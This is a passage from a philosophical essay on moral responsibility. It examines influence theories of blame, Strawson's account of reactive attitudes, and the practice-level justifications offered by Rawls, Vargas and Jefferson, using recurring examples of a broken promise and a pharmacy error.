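Nowell-Smith accepted that people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise. On Campbell's reading, he took this to mean that a person could have acted otherwise if he or his circumstances had been different. Nowell-Smith denied that it ever means the person could have acted otherwise while he and his circumstances were exactly the same. Campbell replied that we are asking about this man with this character, so what an imaginary man with another character could have done is of no interest.

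Campbell thought more highly of G. E. Moore's suggestion that "he could have acted otherwise" means that he would have done so if he had chosen to. If a man breaks his leg at one o'clock, he can't keep an appointment at two whatever he chooses, and we don't blame him. But a liar could obviously have told the truth if he had chosen to. Campbell argued that we want to know whether the liar could have *chosen* to, and he thought that this requires a break in the chain of causes.

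A defender of the influence theory can explain why the imaginary man matters. If Martin would have stayed at his desk had he cared more about Ruth, then getting him to care more may keep him there next time. That gives us a reason to care what he does in future. But Campbell asked whether we can properly blame him for what he did on Thursday, and Moore's analysis doesn't show that we can.

### The dead and the innocent

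Schlick claimed to be explaining what people ordinarily mean by responsibility, so Campbell tested the theory against ordinary judgements. Historians hold people responsible for wars and massacres centuries after their deaths, when no sanction can improve their motives. The natural revision is to ask whether sanctions could have influenced them at the time. Campbell considered this but objected that Schlick could not accept it, because on Schlick's theory responsibility matters only as a means of controlling future conduct. Bonicalzi finds the objection unpersuasive because, in her view, Schlick needs only the theoretical possibility of identifying the person in whom the causes of the act converged.

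If the test applies to the time of the act, the theory correctly implies that dead wrongdoers were responsible for what they did. But it does not explain why anyone should blame them now, though the living may learn something from such blame. Klampfer accepts that blaming dead wrongdoers makes no sense.

Innocent people are a more serious problem for the theory. Paul, for example, would become more dependable if he were given a scolding he didn't deserve. Richard Arneson's revision of Smart's theory can deal with this case. Klampfer quotes Arneson's *The Smart theory of moral responsibility and desert* (2003), which says that being responsible for an act you have done means being a fit object of praise or blame for it, depending on its quality. On this account, you are a fit object if praising or blaming you for the act would improve the future by changing how likely you are to do something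 similar again.

This definition rules out blaming Paul, because he broke no promise. It also rules out scapegoating, because only effects on the agent count, not the benefits of frightening other people or satisfying a crowd. The same restriction closes the gap in the derivation of the excuses.

Klampfer's own definition is more open to the critics' objection, because it includes improvements in other people's conduct. He borrows an example from David Miller, in which a teacher returns from break to a messy classroom and doesn't know who is to blame. She may hold one boy, Johnny, responsible on suspicion, or make the whole class responsible. Miller says such decisions can be justified or unjustified, but not correct or incorrect. Klampfer infers that we could justifiably assign responsibility to people even if we could never correctly identify anyone as responsible. But if the teacher punishes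 the whole class, she punishes children who did nothing, which is what the critics object to.

Arneson's version has trouble with people who did something harmful but were not at fault. Suppose Irene had no reason to doubt the label on the morphine, but blaming her would make her test every bottle from then on. Blame would make a similar accident less likely, so Arneson's version seems to imply that she is responsible. Arneson could reply that the quality of her act depends on what she knew, and that she did nothing blameworthy. But then she is excused because she was not at fault, regardless of whether blame would influence her.

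The same difficulty arises in Campbell's example of a sincere but muddle-headed man who suffers greatly to do what he takes to be his duty, though doing it endangers everyone else. We might feel entitled to penalise him in the hope of changing his behaviour, but we might not think him wicked and might even admire him.

### The incorrigible and the resistant

If someone has become so hardened that no reproach or penalty will change him, the theory implies that he isn't responsible. We would ordinarily think him at least as blameworthy as someone who can still feel shame. Klampfer agrees that we ought not to blame a person if blaming him can't improve his behaviour. He treats punishment separately, since detaining an incorrigible offender would still protect other people. This deals with the danger, but it still excuses the worst offenders from blame that milder ones would receive.

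Klampfer also accepts that if two people do the same thing for the same reason and with the same results, we may have to blame one much more because he is harder to change. This has an odd result in Nora's case, where the blame she should receive rises as she becomes more stubborn, then drops to nothing when she becomes completely stubborn. Each reproach moved her concern for her flatmate a quarter of the way towards 2, and after three reproaches she stopped taking the coffee. If each had moved it only a twentieth of the way, she would have needed fourteen. If reproaches had not moved it at all, there would have been no point in blaming her even once.

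Klampfer defends unequal blame by pointing out that we tolerate fairly large differences between sentences for similar offences. But people who accept these differences often assume that some offenders were guiltier, and they tend to complain when they learn otherwise.

He has three further replies to the charge that such blame is undeserved. The first is that desert may have no basis if determinism is true. The second is that even if it has one, we can't measure it. The third is that even if we could, better conduct might matter more. The first and third would be important if they were right, but they depend on disputes that the theory was supposed to avoid. The second does not answer the complaint about unequal treatment, because we can see that two people are equally at fault without knowing exactly how much blame either deserves. The effects of sanctions aren't always easy to predict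 either, as Alsobay and Rand's widely varying results showed.

### Dogs and small children

Campbell's best-known example is a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishment may well teach the dog not to do so again, but we don't regard it as morally responsible. Similarly, a four-year-old may learn more from one scolding than his grandfather would from twenty, yet the child is less responsible. Arneson's revision does not solve either problem, because the dog and the child did the act, and blame would make them less likely to repeat it.

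The theory also has trouble with degrees of responsibility. Campbell observed that we make allowances for a criminal with a terrible upbringing, although we have no reason to think he would respond to sanctions any more or less than other people. We seem to be asking how hard it was for him to behave well, rather than how easily we could improve him.

Campbell concluded that responsibility requires freedom from causal determination. He said that we excuse the dog because we think it couldn't help what it did, whereas we believe human beings usually can. But the reason could also be that the dog lacks understanding. It can learn that taking chops leads to a beating, but it can't understand that they belong to somebody else or that this is a reason to leave them alone. The child is only beginning to understand such things, and the grandfather has understood them for decades. These differences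 in understanding don't require uncaused choices, so the dog can be a good counterexample to Schlick without supporting Campbell's own view.

Klampfer's general reply is that our ordinary idea of responsibility is too confused to be worth preserving. Experiments have found that people's judgements change when the same case is described abstractly instead of concretely, or when the wrongdoer is a friend instead of a stranger. This is a fair objection to relying on intuitions about difficult cases. But hardly anyone is unsure whether the dog is responsible, and a theory that gets this case wrong needs better support than people's inconsistency about other cases. A defender could require that the influence work through an understanding of moral reasons. This would exclude the dog and most of the ways we influence small children, but then susceptibility to influence would no longer be enough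 for responsibility.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Philosophers also object that the theory confuses whether someone is responsible with whether it is useful to hold them responsible. Neil Levy, whom Klampfer quotes, says that we might have good reason to express blame that we are not justified in feeling. P. F. Strawson objected in 1962 that the usefulness of such responses is the wrong sort of basis for them. In a standard example from the theory of value, an evil demon threatens to punish you unless you admire a saucer of mud. You have an excellent reason to try to admire the mud, but it is no more admirable than before. Similarly, the fact that blaming Martin would do some good may not make him blameworthy.

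Klampfer replies that nobody has found a principled way to separate the right kind of reason for an attitude from the wrong kind. He may be right, but the saucer of mud is clearly a case of the wrong kind. He also argues that even if nobody were really responsible for anything, the psychological and social benefits could still give us good reasons to go on holding people responsible. A responsibility sceptic could say much the same. The theory then offers a reason to treat Martin as if he were responsible, but no longer explains how he can be responsible in a deterministic world.

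The early theorists applied their test to one act of blame at a time, so every case in which blame would fail to influence a responsible person, or would influence someone who wasn't responsible, became a counterexample. Manuel Vargas and Anneli Jefferson try to avoid this by appealing to good effects only to justify the whole practice of holding people responsible, and using the norms within that practice to decide whom we should blame.

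## Strawson's defence of resentment, gratitude and blame

Before Vargas and Jefferson, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson found a different fault in the early theory. Schlick, Nowell-Smith and Smart treated blame mainly as a tool for changing conduct, but when Ruth blames Martin, she is reacting to how he treated her. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) argued that these theorists had lost sight of reactions like hers. He thought their opponents had kept such reactions in view but had failed to accept that the theory lacked nothing else. He hoped that recognising this would reconcile the two sides.

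### The optimist and the pessimist

Strawson's "optimist" defends blame and punishment as the early theorists did, by pointing to their effects on conduct, which determinism does not threaten. On this view, the only freedom these practices require is the absence of conditions that make blame inappropriate, such as compulsion, insanity or ignorance. If this definition seems too negative, the optimist can add that people often decide what to do, know what they are doing and act for the reasons they think they have, all of which is consistent with determinism.

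The "pessimist" accepts all this but asks why freedom of this kind should justify blame. The optimist's only answer is that blame works on people who have it. The pessimist replies that this is the wrong sort of basis, because people must really deserve the blame they get. He adds that they can deserve it only if they have a further kind of freedom, which requires determinism to be false.

Strawson agrees that the optimist has left something out, but thinks it is the reactive attitudes rather than a further kind of freedom. These are emotions such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt, and they respond to people's quality of will, meaning their goodwill, ill will or indifference. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Resentment reflects a demand that other people show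 us a reasonable degree of regard. Ruth resents how little her reliance on Martin mattered to him. She would not have resented a computer fault that put the same error in the application.

Indignation is a similar reaction to how people treat others, and guilt is a reaction to how we have treated someone ourselves. Strawson thought these attitudes are either all justified or all unjustified, since they all express the same demand for regard. *Strawsonian Incompatibilism* (2022) questions this, and suggests that someone could consistently think determinism is compatible with the responsibility involved in personal resentment but not with the kind involved in moral indignation.

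### Excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

Strawson looked at the pleas that ordinarily lead us to give up resentment, to find out what could make these attitudes inappropriate. An excuse shows that an act did not express the ill will or indifference it seemed to. If Ruth learns that she gave Martin the wrong date, or that he spent Thursday evening in hospital with his daughter, she no longer has reason to resent what he did. She still sees him as someone who owes her regard, but she now knows that he did not fail to show it.

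An exemption changes how we see the person. It may be temporary, as when someone is under great strain or acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, or lasting, as with a small child or someone with severe delusions. In such cases we partly or wholly suspend the demand for regard itself. Irene has an excuse if the supplier mislabelled the morphine, and an exemption if she was psychotic. On the early theory, excuses and exemptions both apply because blame would do no good. Strawson's distinction also helps with Campbell's dog, which cannot understand a demand for regard.

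When we exempt someone, we tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. You can fight or negotiate with someone you see this way, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. In ordinary relationships, we take the contrasting participant attitude. The two can mix, and parents gradually move from the objective attitude towards the participant one as their children grow up.

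We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, to relieve the strains of a relationship, to help with policy or out of curiosity. After Martin's fifth broken promise, Ruth might stop arguing with him and tell him that every deadline is two days earlier than it is. This might work better than reproaching him, but she would be handling him rather than dealing with him as a colleague. Strawson thought the optimist's theory shocked the pessimist because it seemed to recommend treating all offenders like this.

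### Why determinism does not excuse or exempt everyone

If determinism is true, should we give up the reactive attitudes altogether? Strawson considers three ways in which it might follow that we should.

Determinism would give everyone an excuse only if it implied that nobody ever acts from ill will or indifference, and it does not imply this. Martin went to the match because he cared more about it than about his promise, whatever had caused him to care more.

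Determinism might instead exempt everyone. Strawson replies that no consistent thesis could imply that everyone is abnormal. He admits that this is too quick, and it is. If everyone went blind, blindness would no longer be abnormal, but nobody could see. Similarly, if we exempt people because they lack some capacity, everyone could turn out to lack it.

Heyndels, in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, discusses Pamela Hieronymi's defence of the argument. Hieronymi imagines a society in which everyone has only the memory and self-control that we have when fairly drunk. Its members would expect less of one another than we do, but still something, and some of them would fall short. In her view, a society's demands adjust to what its members can ordinarily manage, so it could never exempt everyone from them. This is a plausible account of how standards develop, but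 it leaves open whether the adjusted demands would be fair.

Strawson has a better argument, based on why we exempt people. We exempt a man with severe delusions because he can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because we think his behaviour is determined. Psychoanalysts suspend their ordinary reactions to a patient, hoping to bring his behaviour under the control of his conscious purposes. If they succeed, they no longer need to suspend these reactions, although on the determinist's view his behaviour is as determined as before. Likewise, children become responsible gradually, but it would be absurd to say that their behaviour gradually stops being determined.

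This shows that determinism is not our reason for the exemptions we now make, but it might still be a good reason for further ones. A sceptic may think that ordinary practice has overlooked something, and that we should use our ability to take the objective attitude towards normal people far more often, or even all the time. Strawson gives two replies to this third possibility.

### Whether we could give up these attitudes

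Strawson's first reply is that we can't give up resentment and gratitude. He finds it "practically inconceivable" that a theoretical belief could end human relationships as we know them, and having such relationships means being open to these attitudes. Gary Watson, quoted by Heyndels, responds, "So what if it's true?" A father may be unable to stop favouring one of his children, but that doesn't make the favouritism fair. Szigeti, in *Revisiting Strawsonian Arguments from Inescapability*, distinguishes several arguments of this kind in Strawson's work and finds none of them convincing.

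Perhaps this misunderstands the claim. Emilsson (2025), in *Strawson's Inescapability Claim*, argues that the claim was never about what is psychologically possible, and that Strawson explicitly rejected that reading. Strawson compares our commitment to the reactive attitudes with our commitment to induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. We can ask whether past experience supports a particular prediction, but we never chose to learn from experience in general, and we could not give it up. In his view, the framework of reactive attitudes likewise "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification".

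Heyndels thinks this is what Strawson meant, but doubts that it will persuade incompatibilists that their question is meaningless. The two commitments also differ, because we can suspend resentment for a while, as Strawson says, but nobody can stop relying on past experience, even briefly. Resentment also often leads people to hurt someone, who may reasonably ask for a justification.

### Whether we would lose too much

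Strawson's second reply is that if we could choose whether to give up these attitudes, the rational way to decide would be to ask only what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would not affect the answer. The losses would be enormous, because we would give up gratitude, forgiveness and the love that two adults feel for each other, and be left in what he calls human isolation.

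This is a strong reason not to give up all the reactive attitudes, but a sceptic doesn't have to propose that. Pereboom has suggested that relationships could survive without the more harmful attitudes. Ruth could be hurt by what Martin did, tell him so and stop relying on him, without resenting him. She could also go on feeling grateful to Paul. To defend resentment in particular, Strawson would have to show that we can't have gratitude and love without it, or that resentment is valuable enough to keep for its own sake.

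The reply may also seem to change the subject, because the pessimist asked whether blaming people is fair and Strawson tells him what we would lose if we stopped. McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* (2014), says this resembles a "bait and switch", though she thinks it can be defended.

### Useful resentment and fitting resentment

If someone offers you £1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the usefulness of resenting Martin doesn't show that Ruth's resentment fits what he did. In resenting him, she sees his action as showing disregard for her, and sees him as someone she may expect better of. Her resentment fits the offence only if she is right about both. If he had been in hospital with his daughter, it would not fit, even if it would make him more careful for years.

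Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason objection. Miller (2014), in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, discusses Stephen Darwall's version, which is based on the authority to make demands. If a man is standing on your foot, your pain gives anyone who can help a reason to get him off it. Your demand that he move gives the man himself another reason, but only if you have the authority to make it. On Miller's account of the objection, a reason to want this authority is not a reason to believe you have it.

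The objection still allows Ruth to consider consequences when deciding whether to express her resentment, and parents to consider them when deciding which feelings to encourage in their children. But it applies to more than deterrence. If resentment belongs to a valuable way of life, we have a reason to be glad we feel it, but that doesn't show that anyone's resentment fits what someone did. So Strawson's second reply seems to face the same difficulty as the optimist's theory.

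Darwall uses the name "Strawson's Point" for the objection that usefulness is not the right sort of basis for blame. Miller notes, however, that this remark belongs to Strawson's imaginary pessimist, and that Strawson ends by saying the optimist's view is right if we radically modify it. Miller thinks Strawson distinguished two standpoints. When we are involved with other people, usefulness looks like the wrong kind of reason for blaming them. When we stand back, we can ask which dispositions to feel guilt or resentment would do the most good and gradually cultivate them. For example, meat-eaters who watch enough animal-rights videos may begin to feel guilty about eating steak.

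In his 1985 book *Skepticism and Naturalism*, Strawson denied that either standpoint is more correct than the other. He held that some actions really are blameworthy from the participant standpoint, though none are from the objective standpoint, and that there is no further standpoint from which to choose between them. Anyone who wants to know whether Martin is really to blame will find this answer hard to accept.

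### McGeer's consequentialist reading

McGeer goes further than Miller and reads Strawson as an indirect consequentialist. Consequentialists hold that the right choice is the one that best promotes the good. Indirect consequentialists add that people often promote it better if they don't aim at it directly. Her main example is friendship. Friendships make the world better, but someone who helped a friend only after calculating the benefit to the world would hardly be a friend. So a consequentialist has reason to think like a friend, who simply helps when asked to move furniture, and to reconsider only when there is an unusual warning sign, such as a request to help move a body.

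On this reading, the external rationale for holding people responsible is that it regulates behaviour by developing their moral capacities. The internal justification for an individual act of blame is that the person blamed can understand and meet the demand it expresses. Exempting conditions such as psychosis are warning signs that someone may be unable to do so. The external rationale does not support every effective method of control, because the method is part of the good in question. Similarly, you can want to change someone's mind by argument without thinking that this aim entitles you to drug him.

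This would give Strawson a standard for reforming our practices, and explain why he says we may have good reason to drop those that turn out not to work. It would also make his appeal to gains and losses relevant, because for a consequentialist, whether the whole practice is justified depends only on whether it does more good than the alternatives.

But this reading is hard to reconcile with Strawson's denial that the framework permits an external justification. Quigley (2024), in *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, points out that a sophisticated consequentialist is willing to appeal to consequences whenever there is time and opportunity to reflect, so there is ultimately only one set of standards. Strawson, by contrast, puts the general framework beyond review. He discusses gains and losses to answer a question about a choice he thinks we could never have.

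The analogy with friendship is also imperfect. The request to move a body is a warning that acting as a friend may do harm, whereas psychosis is a sign that someone can't respond to moral demands. If Martin is so touchy that reproaches make him less reliable, blaming him does harm even though he understands what Ruth expects. A consequentialist should want a warning there too, but Strawson's account of exemptions doesn't provide one.

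Even if McGeer is right about what Strawson meant, the pessimist can insist that his question is about fairness rather than good effects. But the theory she describes does not depend on her reading of Strawson. Jacob Barrett's *Optimism About Moral Responsibility* (2020) defends a modified optimism in its own right, according to which our practices as a whole are justified because they both regulate behaviour and make personal relationships possible.

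### Quigley's minimal compatibilism

Quigley also explains the reactive attitudes by their social function, but doesn't use that function as the standard for deciding who is to blame. He starts from an argument by the political philosopher Gerald Gaus about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people, like the players in the public goods games, each do better by cheating, although both would do better if neither did. Laws that punish cheats don't settle the problem, because the officials who enforce them have their own opportunities to cheat. Gaus concludes that self-interested reasoning can't sustain cooperation. Groups do better if their members are disposed to follow rules and to punish people who break them, even at a cost to themselves, and resentment and anger supply the motive.

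The Zurich players who paid to punish strangers they would not meet again seem to have had this disposition. But students in Muscat and Athens also punished one another, and did not cooperate more as a result. The argument plausibly explains why people feel resentment, but it is weaker evidence that modern societies, with their courts and contracts, could not manage with much less of it.

Quigley can accept much of this, because he defends only the minimum of backward-looking blame and punishment that a cooperative society needs. He thinks evolution may have made us far more punitive than that. He recommends finding the minimum by experiment, treating offenders more humanely and accepting more excuses for as long as cooperation survives. He does not aim to maximise welfare. Somewhat more punishment than the minimum might do more good, but a sceptic about desert could still object that the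 extra punishment was unfair.

Within the practice, people judge who is to blame by ordinary standards, which don't refer to determinism or social benefits. Quigley compares these standards with the rules of baseball. A batter with three strikes can't argue that he is not out because there ought to be four. After the game he can campaign for a fourth strike because it would make baseball more fun, but if he succeeds, the new rule won't refer to fun either. Quigley makes the same point about humour, following David Shoemaker. It may be a mistake to say that a cruel joke isn't funny when everyone is laughing, but it makes sense to say that it shouldn't be, and people's sense of humour can change as a result.

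If people came to believe that blame exists only for its social function, they might start asking whether each instance of it was useful, and the practice could collapse. Quigley replies that professional athletes know their purpose is to entertain but still play to win. He grants that the question is ultimately sociological. He also feels the tension himself when he reads about Robert Harris, a callous murderer who had an extremely traumatic childhood. Harsh punishment seems less fitting to him once he knows about the childhood, but he still feels that some punishment is fitting.

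### Doubts about the whole practice

People can use a society's internal standards to criticise behaviour that is common there. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, recognises that Strawson's approach seems to lead to relativism, since if a society's practices help to set its moral standards, whatever is common there might seem acceptable. Part of her answer, as Heyndels reports it, is that people can hold to ideals that nearly everyone around them violates, and criticise others for violating them, though they may suffer greatly for doing so.

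Someone who doubts the whole practice objects instead that a person could meet our standards for blameworthiness without being blameworthy. Witch-hunters had detailed standards for deciding who was a witch, and a woman could meet all of them without being a witch, because witches didn't exist. In baseball, by contrast, the rules alone determine what it is to be out. Quigley's reply to the sceptic depends on blameworthiness being like being out. If it is, then Martin is blameworthy as long as he meets the standards of our practice, and it is a conceptual mistake to say that determinism shows he isn't.

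In one respect this is more convincing than it may sound, because resentment responds to something real. People do treat one another with ill will and indifference, whereas there were no witches. Martin did care more about a football match than about his promise to Ruth, and that is true whatever caused it.

But a sceptic about basic desert can agree that Martin showed disregard, and that our practice counts this as a reason to blame him, and still deny that he deserves to suffer even slightly for it. Quigley is wrong to infer that no injustice can remain once we have made every justified reform. A country may need to conscript soldiers to survive, but this does not show that the conscripts deserve to be sent to the front. Similarly, if society would collapse without blame, Ruth has an excellent reason to want people to go on blaming one another, but it is the same kind of reason as the offer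 of £1,000 for believing that the number of stars is even.

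## Justifying the practice as a whole instead of each act of blame

The good effects of blame might justify the practice as a whole, while the rules of the practice determine whether Martin is to blame. Those rules concern what he did and why, so Ruth doesn't have to predict how her reproach will affect him. The philosopher John Rawls worked out this structure for punishment and promising in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). Vargas and Jefferson have since applied it to moral responsibility.

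### Rawls's judge and legislator

In Rawls's example, a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and his father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy had asked why people put one another in jail at all, his father would have talked about protecting good people from bad ones. A judge deciding J's case looks at what J did, while a legislator deciding whether to have prisons looks at their effects. Rawls thought retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers merit punishment, were right about the judge, and utilitarians were right about the legislator. On Smart's theory, by contrast, anyone who blames someone has to consider the effects each time, as a legislator does.

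Critics had objected that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man if that would stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls replied by asking who would have the authority to do it. He imagined an institution called "telishment", under which officials may frame an innocent person during such a wave whenever they think it would serve society. Nothing would keep these officials in check. People would not know whether a convict was guilty, and would wonder whether they might be next. Rawls compared punishment to a system of prices, which can guide people only if they know the prices in advance.

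A similar argument applies to blame. Paul would become more dependable if Ruth scolded him for something he hadn't done, but a practice that allowed this would make scolding less informative. Martin can learn from Ruth's reproach that she takes the deadline seriously only because she would be less likely to reproach him if she didn't. If she scolded anyone who might benefit, whatever she thought of their conduct, he would learn nothing from it. This is a good reason to expect the most useful practice to spare the innocent. But it is only a claim about likely effects, and Rawls said only that a utilitarian justification of telishment is "most unlikely".

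Suppose Martin enjoyed the match so much that going really was best on the whole. On Rawls's account of promises, Martin still couldn't offer this as a defence, because people make promises precisely to give up the right to decide on such grounds, so that others can plan. The practice of promising allows some excuses, such as extremely severe consequences, but not this one.

Rawls applied the same reasoning to a promise that nobody else knows about, which a son makes to his dying father about the estate. Breaking it would not weaken anyone's trust in promises, but the son is still bound because he promised. If he considered exempting secret promises from the practice, he would find a good reason not to, because people often want to make such promises and would no longer be able to.

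### Vargas's agency cultivation model

Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), justifies our responsibility practices by how they help make us responsive to moral considerations. He calls this the agency cultivation model. An individual act of blame need not have this effect. Ruth's indignation may leave Martin unmoved, but a general readiness to feel indignation can still help keep the practice stable and effective. The practice is also meant to do more than change behaviour. It should help Nora notice that her flatmate will go without coffee and give his loss more weight, rather than only lead her to expect a sanction.

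Vargas defines responsible agents by their abilities, not by whether this practice improves them. They can form beliefs, intentions and plans, detect the relevant moral considerations in their circumstances, and govern their conduct by those considerations. If Martin failed to do this on Thursday, then for Vargas, whether he could have done it depends on what he would have done in similar situations. Perhaps he would have stayed at his desk if the match had mattered less, or if Ruth had mentioned the application at lunch. If he would have kept his promise in a suitable proportion of these situations, he had the capacity. The situations have to differ a little from the real one because, if determinism is true, in exactly the same situation he would go to the match every time.

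For Vargas, the required similarity and the suitable proportion are whatever an ideally informed observer would choose as best for cultivating moral agency. His account of responsible agency is therefore less separate from the question of whether blame is good policy than it first appears. We would have to know whether it is good policy to blame people like Martin before we could use the test to say whether he had the capacity, and by then we would hardly need the test.

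Vargas also holds that these capacities depend on a person's social circumstances as well as on the person. On a quiet night at the pharmacy, Irene might reliably notice that a customer is frightened, but she might be unable to when she is working alone with forty people waiting. She could then be responsible for ignoring a customer's fear on the quiet night but not on the busy one, though her character is the same on both.

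The theory also includes norms for praising and blaming responsible agents, and these can be backward-looking, like ordinary norms. If a practice with such norms cultivates moral agency well, Ruth may judge Martin by the regard he showed her and say that he deserved her reproach, in the non-basic sense of desert.

Vargas accepts that he is revising the ordinary idea of responsibility. In *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, Vargas (2006) explained that he thinks common sense conflicts with determinism in some deep way. In his view, a revised concept should fit a scientifically plausible picture of the world and justify a sizable part of what we now do and feel when we hold people responsible. He answered the objection that this changes the subject by saying that a theory of responsibility is meant to establish when we are entitled to treat people in these ways, and that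 what we call the result is secondary.

### Jefferson's alternative

Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, agrees with Vargas about what justifies the practice, but wants to keep Smart's close link between the purpose of holding people responsible and what makes them responsible. On her account, a responsible agent is someone whose moral agency other people can develop and maintain by holding that person responsible.

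This resembles the definition Campbell found in Schlick, except that the influence has to work through moral understanding, and the person need only be open to it in general. Requiring moral understanding excludes Campbell's dog. Because general openness is enough, Martin is responsible even if he never listens to Ruth, as long as he can learn from others holding him to account.

Jefferson also replies to the objection that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for blame. She agrees that we have to look backwards to judge what Martin did and whether he showed ill will. But we then have to decide how to respond, and she thinks a response is justified by its effects on relationships and moral agency. A Strawsonian could answer that Ruth's resentment is already a response, and that it fits Martin's disregard whatever its effects.

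A stranger case is a person of great moral wisdom who still has faults but cannot develop any further. Jefferson's definition seems to imply that nobody should blame this person for acting wrongly. She doubts that such a person exists, because anyone who does an avoidable wrong still has some wisdom or self-control to gain, and other people's expectations can help. If the person fails only when doing right is extremely hard, she agrees that blame is unwarranted, but her reason is the difficulty, not the person's inability to develop further.

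### Hardened wrongdoers, psychopaths, children and the dead

Suppose Martin ignores Ruth's complaint because he doesn't respect her judgement. Vargas's and Jefferson's theories both allow that he is blameworthy, which is an advantage over testing each act of blame by its effects. The two theories differ over someone whom nobody's blame could improve. Vargas holds that such a person's responsibility depends on the capacities he had when he acted. Jefferson exempts him, though she expects such people to be very rare. She would still call his actions cruel and use sanctions to deter him, but she wouldn't expect him to recognise that he had done wrong.

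Jefferson argues that there is no point in making moral demands of someone who is "morally colour blind". This makes sense for a person who can't understand the demands. But a loan shark might understand perfectly well what he does to his borrowers and have stopped caring years ago. If no reproach could ever change him, Jefferson's definition exempts him too, although he isn't morally colour blind. She could reply that anyone who understands moral reasons might in principle still come to act on them. But then his understanding seems to make him responsible, whether or not blame could in fact improve him.

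Some philosophers think psychopaths lack moral understanding. Jefferson considers the evidence debatable, but holds that psychopaths are not morally responsible to the extent that they lack such understanding, though they may still be legally responsible. Vargas has also argued that psychopathic killers are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy. On the theory in his book, it would matter whether they can detect moral considerations and act on them. The two theories therefore probably agree about psychopaths, so the loan shark is a better test of how they differ.

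Children are a harder case for Jefferson than for Vargas. People commonly say that a small child is not yet responsible, but that we should hold her responsible so that she becomes responsible. Vargas can accept this because he separates who is responsible from what justifies the practice. Jefferson can't, and argues instead that responsibility comes in degrees. When a small child, Jane, kicks Jimmy, an adult tells her off, asks how she would feel if he had kicked her, and perhaps takes away her half hour of computer games. The adult explains more and punishes less than with someone older, and may be partly acting. If a one-year-old hits someone, the adult just moves the child's hand away and says no. Jefferson thinks we hold children like Jane partly responsible because they are partly responsible, and hold them more fully responsible as they grow up.

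Treating responsibility as a matter of degree describes how people treat children better than a sharp line would. It also answers Campbell's point that a four-year-old may learn more from a scolding than his grandfather would. Jefferson denies that people are more responsible the more easily we can influence them, and says their capacity to respond to moral reasons is what matters. But if that capacity determines how responsible someone is, it is unclear why susceptibility to blame should determine whether they are responsible at all. Her theory then looks much closer to Vargas's.

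The dead can't learn anything from us, so Jefferson concludes that, strictly speaking, they are not blameworthy now. But she says they acted badly, were responsible at the time, and could appropriately have been blamed while they were alive. She adds that we still have good reason to condemn them, because living people care about their own posthumous reputations and because condemning the dead strengthens our own commitments. This is more plausible than denying that a dead tyrant was ever responsible, but it still implies that he stopped being blameworthy for a massacre when he died. Vargas's theory avoids this result if we apply his test to the tyrant's capacities when he ordered the massacre.

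### Blaming someone for other people's benefit

In Smart's example, a stupid boy can't do his homework however much anyone threatens him, but his classmates might work harder if the teacher blamed him. According to Jefferson, McGeer sees a gap in Vargas's theory here. Vargas justifies the practice as a whole by its general effects, but decides who is responsible by their capacities. The practice with the best effects might therefore hold some people responsible who are not.

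Jefferson's definition makes responsibility depend on whether someone can benefit morally from the practice, but this doesn't close the gap, because she also counts the practice's effects on those who blame and those who watch. The boy would not become responsible just because blaming him was useful to others, but the benefits might still justify blaming him. He would then be a tool for his classmates' moral development. Vargas has since extended the list of possible benefits. The abstract of his 2021 paper *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility*, on PhilArchive, describes responsibility practices as working partly through costly signals about who is suitable to cooperate with. Such signals could be useful to bystanders even if the person blamed learned nothing.

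Jefferson considers four responses. One is to accept that enough benefit to others would justify blaming the boy, and another is to stop counting benefits to others. She rejects both. She adds a rule against blaming people who are not responsible, whatever good it would do. She also argues that blaming them would not improve anyone's moral agency.

She supports the claim about moral agency with the example of severely autistic teenagers who cannot speak and who attack their families under stress. The families may need to restrain them, but treating the teenagers as fully blameworthy would show a lack of compassion and a misunderstanding of what moral agency requires. This is convincing when everyone knows about a teenager's condition, but less so when his classmates think he is lazy, since their mistake is why blaming him might make them work harder. Rawls's argument about telishment helps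 here, because if teachers had general permission to blame pupils in such cases, the pupils would eventually find out and take blame less seriously. But an occasional secret exception might still do more good than harm.

The rule against blaming the non-responsible would exclude even that exception. The rule may look arbitrary in a theory based on effects, but Jefferson replies, as Vargas does, that someone can justify responsibility practices by their effects without being a consequentialist about everything. She is right that these positions are consistent, but she now relies on fairness to protect the boy, and the pessimist thinks blaming Martin is unfair too, because earlier causes fixed the values that led him to the match. She could answer that Martin, unlike the boy, can learn from blame. That explains why blaming him is useful, but he might also learn from unfair treatment. Jefferson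 does not claim to have fully resolved the problem.

### Why follow the rule when it does no good here?

Suppose Ruth knows that Martin is blameworthy under the rules, but also that reproaching him will make him less reliable. If the rules exist for their good effects, why should she follow them when doing so would have bad effects?

She might do so because she is a poor judge of when blame will work. Imagine 100 similar cases in which a reproach would prevent a later broken promise in 70, make no difference in 20, and provoke an extra broken promise in 10. If she always reproaches people, there will be 70 − 10 = 60 fewer broken promises. If she could always pick out the right cases, there would be 70 fewer. But if she misjudges one case in five, she will speak up in only 56 of the 70 cases where it helps and in 2 of the 10 where it backfires, so there will be 56 − 2 = 54 fewer. With these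 numbers, she should follow the rule if she misjudges more than one case in eight. Jefferson, like McGeer's indirect consequentialist, adds that people may improve one another more if they don't aim at improvement every time they blame someone.

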